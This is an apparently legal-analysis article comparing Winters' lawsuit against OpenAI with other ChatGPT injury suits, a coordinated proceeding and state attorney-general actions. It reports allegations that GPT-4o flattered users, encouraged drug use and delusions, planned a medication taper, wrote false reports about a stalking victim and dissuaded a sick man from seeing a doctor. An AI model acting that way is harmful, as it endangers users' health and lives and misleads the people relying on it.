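Neither side has an obvious reason to keep Winters out of the group. His lawyers proposed it, OpenAI supported it, and he sued in the same court over the same model. The best objection is that his injury, a blood clot, is different. His lawyers' petition called the original suits the "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", and in August MLex was still describing the plaintiffs' allegations as about suicide and self-harm. The court's title for the group is broader, though, and fits his injury much better.

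If Winters' case remained separate, Schulman's rulings would not bind its judge, but that judge would very likely read them and might wait for them.

### The student who died of an overdose

The most similar suit when Winters filed was *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, which the family of Samuel Nelson had brought in May. Nelson was a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced. His parents allege that GPT-4o encouraged his drug use, gave him detailed advice and failed to warn him about lethal combinations, according to the Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use that led to son's* (2026). They describe the chatbot as an unlicensed medical adviser and a "drug coach".

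Nelson, like Winters, used GPT-4o, so his parents' request to pause ChatGPT Health will probably meet the same objection, that the request concerns a different product.

Nelson's parents may find medical causation easier to prove than Winters will. A toxicology report can identify the drugs that killed someone, and the chats can show what ChatGPT said about combining them. Winters has to prove either that sitting still caused his clots or that a doctor would have found them in time.

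In both cases, it is uncertain what the man would have done without ChatGPT. OpenAI can argue that Nelson would have taken drugs anyway and that Winters would have stayed at home anyway. Nelson cannot testify, so his parents must rely on the chats and on people who knew him. Winters can testify that he would have gone to a hospital, but OpenAI's lawyers can cross-examine him about every warning he ignored.

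The unlicensed-practice claim is stronger in Winters' case than in *Turner-Scott*. Winters was sick, and ChatGPT allegedly named his illness and planned his recovery. Advice about recreational drugs, as in *Turner-Scott*, looks less like treatment, even when it includes doses. A judge could therefore reject the claim in *Turner-Scott* and still accept it for Winters, but the reverse is hard to imagine.

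Jurors may also sympathise more with Winters than with Nelson. They could blame Nelson for taking drugs, and his parents would then receive less, because California reduces a family's damages if the dead person's carelessness contributed to the death. Winters' lawyers can present him as a patient who followed instructions.

The damages differ too. In a California wrongful-death claim, parents can seek compensation for losing their son's companionship and support, but not for their grief. Winters is suing over his own losses. The "survival damages" that his lawyers requested by mistake would make sense in a suit like the Nelson family's.

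### The epilepsy suit

A suit filed in late October 2026 resembles Winters' even more closely. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy are suing OpenAI in a California state court. They allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. She died earlier that year. Like Winters, they accuse OpenAI of effectively practising medicine without a licence.

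Their allegations include a tapering schedule, which comes close to telling a patient to stop a prescribed drug. Winters doesn't allege that kind of advice, and giving it rules out California's exemption for alternative practitioners. The medical link is also more direct than in his case, because reducing anti-seizure medicine is a well-known cause of seizures, which can be fatal.

If ChatGPT wrote the schedule in 2026, the parents can also cite California's law against AI systems that imply they are licensed, which took effect too late for Winters. They would still have to point to a phrase that implied a licence.

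If the conversations took place after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, the woman must have used a later model. That would make it harder for OpenAI to blame dangerous medical advice on one retired model, and it could give Winters evidence for the court orders he wants against current versions. It would add little to his claim for damages, which depends on what GPT-4o did in 2025.

A California court could address the licensing question through either suit. Winters' lawyers might prefer that the court consider the epilepsy case first, because a plan to reduce a life-saving drug looks more like a doctor's decision than advice to rest in a chair does.

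### Suits over suicide and delusions

Tech Justice Law filed two other suits, *Carrier* and *Lines*, in June 2026, the month before Winters sued. In *Carrier*, a Canadian mother is suing over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. *Lines* is probably the case described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, in which a man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

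Paul Hebert sued in May over psychological harm from using ChatGPT in 2025. His claims include defective design, failure to warn and intentional infliction of emotional distress, which Winters doesn't allege. Tech Observer reports that Hebert filed his suit as related to the coordinated cases.

These plaintiffs face a causation problem that Winters avoids because he never meant to hurt himself. California courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that ends a negligent defendant's liability. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a state appeals court made an exception where the defendant's negligence caused a mental condition that left the person unable to control the suicidal impulse.

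One suicide case could still affect Winters' lawsuit. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued a church after their 24-year-old son, whom its pastors had counselled, killed himself. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who weren't licensed therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT likewise had no duty to refer a sick person to a doctor. But the church's staff had arranged or encouraged many of the son's visits to doctors, whereas Winters alleges that ChatGPT not only failed to refer him to a doctor but persuaded him that he didn't need one.

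### Suits by people whom a user harmed

In a lawsuit filed on April 9, 2026, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT harmed her. She claims that GPT-4o encouraged his delusions and wrote false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6.

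Kahn's order, which affected one account, shows that a San Francisco judge will act quickly against OpenAI when the danger is immediate and the remedy is narrow. Winters no longer faces the danger himself, and he is asking for changes to a service that hundreds of millions of people use.

Doe's allegations could also help Winters show that a safety cut-off was feasible. She says that before she sued, OpenAI deactivated the man's account, and that an employee reviewed and restored it the next day. If so, the company already had a way to cut off a dangerous user. Detecting threats of violence differs from recognising a blood clot, but it is a closer comparison than blocking song lyrics.

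The Florida State University shooting has led to a federal suit with eight claims, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, for reasons that mostly don't apply to Winters, who used ChatGPT himself.

The San Francisco proceeding doesn't control federal suits. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports, for example, that Judge Richard Seeborg doubted the related state case would resolve the Soelberg estate's federal one. A federal judge could therefore rule before Schulman does on whether ChatGPT is a product, though Schulman wouldn't have to follow that ruling.

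### The suits compared

| Suit | Injury | Main claims or accusations | Altman named? | Relief sought | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winters, July 2026 | Blood clots in both lungs; he survived | Eight claims, including unlicensed practice and invasion of privacy | Yes | Damages, changes to ChatGPT and a pause of ChatGPT Health | Reportedly coordinated |
| Turner-Scott, May 2026 | Student's fatal overdose | Failure to warn and unlicensed medical advice | Yes | Damages and a pause of ChatGPT Health | Pending, probably coordinated |
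| Epilepsy suit, October 2026 | Woman's death after ChatGPT planned a reduction in her medicine | Unlicensed practice | Unclear | Damages | Pending in state court |
| Lines, June 2026 | Probably delusions and self-harm | Include negligent undertaking | Yes | Damages | Pending |
| Carrier, June 2026 | Daughter's suicide | Encouraging or aiding suicide | Yes | Damages | Pending, probably coordinated |
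| Hebert, May 2026 | Psychological harm to the user | Six claims, including defective design and emotional distress | Yes | Damages | Filed as related to the coordinated cases |
| Doe, April 2026 | Stalking and harassment by a user | Encouraging the stalker's delusions | Unclear | A lock on the stalker's account, among other relief | Temporary order granted in April |
| Florida State University | Mass shooting by a user | Eight claims | Unclear | Damages | OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss |
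| Raine, August 2025 | 16-year-old's suicide | Seven claims, including product liability and wrongful death | Yes | Damages and safety changes | Coordinated |

### What Winters shares with the other plaintiffs

Adam Raine's parents brought seven claims against OpenAI and Altman in 2025, including product liability, negligence and wrongful death, as Courthouse News reported. Winters' first four claims follow theirs in the same order. The Raines' fifth claim was for unfair competition, which probably explains why Winters' lawyers label his sixth claim as the fifth.

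The lawsuits also give largely the same account of GPT-4o's design. In the November 2025 petition, the lawyers blamed persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, efforts to prolong conversations and constant availability. Winters' list includes the first four, but has the lack of a cut-off in a medical crisis instead of constant availability.

If many users independently saved chats in which GPT-4o discouraged them from seeking help, OpenAI would have trouble dismissing Winters' experience as a rare malfunction. A judge would have to decide which of those chats were similar enough to show a jury. Messages that turned a user against a therapist might qualify, but messages about a conspiracy probably wouldn't.

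The number of suits is weaker evidence than it looks because the suits share lawyers and wording. Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen before October and filed four more on October 14. Similar accusations in those complaints may reflect similar experiences, or the lawyers may have reused a description that worked before. The original chats are much better evidence than the number of complaints.

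The suits also no longer concern only GPT-4o. In the petition, the lawyers argued for coordination partly because all eight plaintiffs' cases involved the same version of ChatGPT. One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. Focal News reports that he began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o. His father alleges that the chatbot did not end the conversation or alert emergency services.

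Suits over later models could help Winters obtain orders about OpenAI's current products. They could also make the group harder to manage, because evidence about GPT-4o's launch does not show how OpenAI tested later models. Schulman might therefore divide the cases by model or type of injury.

Like Winters, other plaintiffs have uncertain ties to California. Habib lived in Lebanon, and Carrier is Canadian. Schulman may therefore have to choose between California law and other laws for much of the group, though the answer could differ by plaintiff.

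### What sets his case apart

Like Winters, Hebert and three of the original petitioners (Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin) are alive. Winters' case is unusual mainly because he had an ordinary physical illness. He was not suicidal or delusional, he took no recreational drugs, and nobody committed a crime. The epilepsy case is the closest match on these points.

This makes his case simpler to explain to a jury, because most people have looked up a symptom and fewer have spent weeks discussing a delusion with a chatbot. OpenAI also can't attribute his injury to a pre-existing mental illness, though it has some basis for attributing it to a physical one, since there is a dispute over whether he already had clots in early June.

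The same difference makes Winters an unlikely choice for an early trial. Judges often begin with a few typical cases so that both sides can estimate what the rest are worth. The two sides would learn little about the value of a suicide case from a verdict about a pulmonary embolism. Winters could wait for years while other plaintiffs go first, unless Schulman creates a separate group for medical advice. That group would have at least three possible members, including *Turner-Scott* and the epilepsy suit.

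Like Winters, the plaintiffs in three of Tech Justice Law's October suits claim invasion of privacy, according to *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026). Those suits concern Habib and two people with mental-health injuries (Tech Justice Law, 2026). If the lawyers are using the same freedom-of-thought theory, Schulman could rule on it for several plaintiffs at once. ChatGPT's stored notes and religious messages give Winters unusually concrete facts to support his claim.

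### The state attorneys general

State governments can sue OpenAI without proving that its advice injured a particular person. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued the company and Altman on June 1, 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits on October 14. In the October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they cite dangerous medical advice as one of the harms, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They also object to OpenAI's collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim about tests of autonomous agents. Attorneys general generally enforce consumer-protection laws on behalf of the public, so they can seek penalties and court orders without having lost money. That makes them better placed than Winters to demand changes to ChatGPT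 Health, which he doesn't say he used. But a penalty goes to the state, and even an order to refund customers would return little more than subscription fees. To be compensated for the embolism, Winters has to win or settle his own suit.
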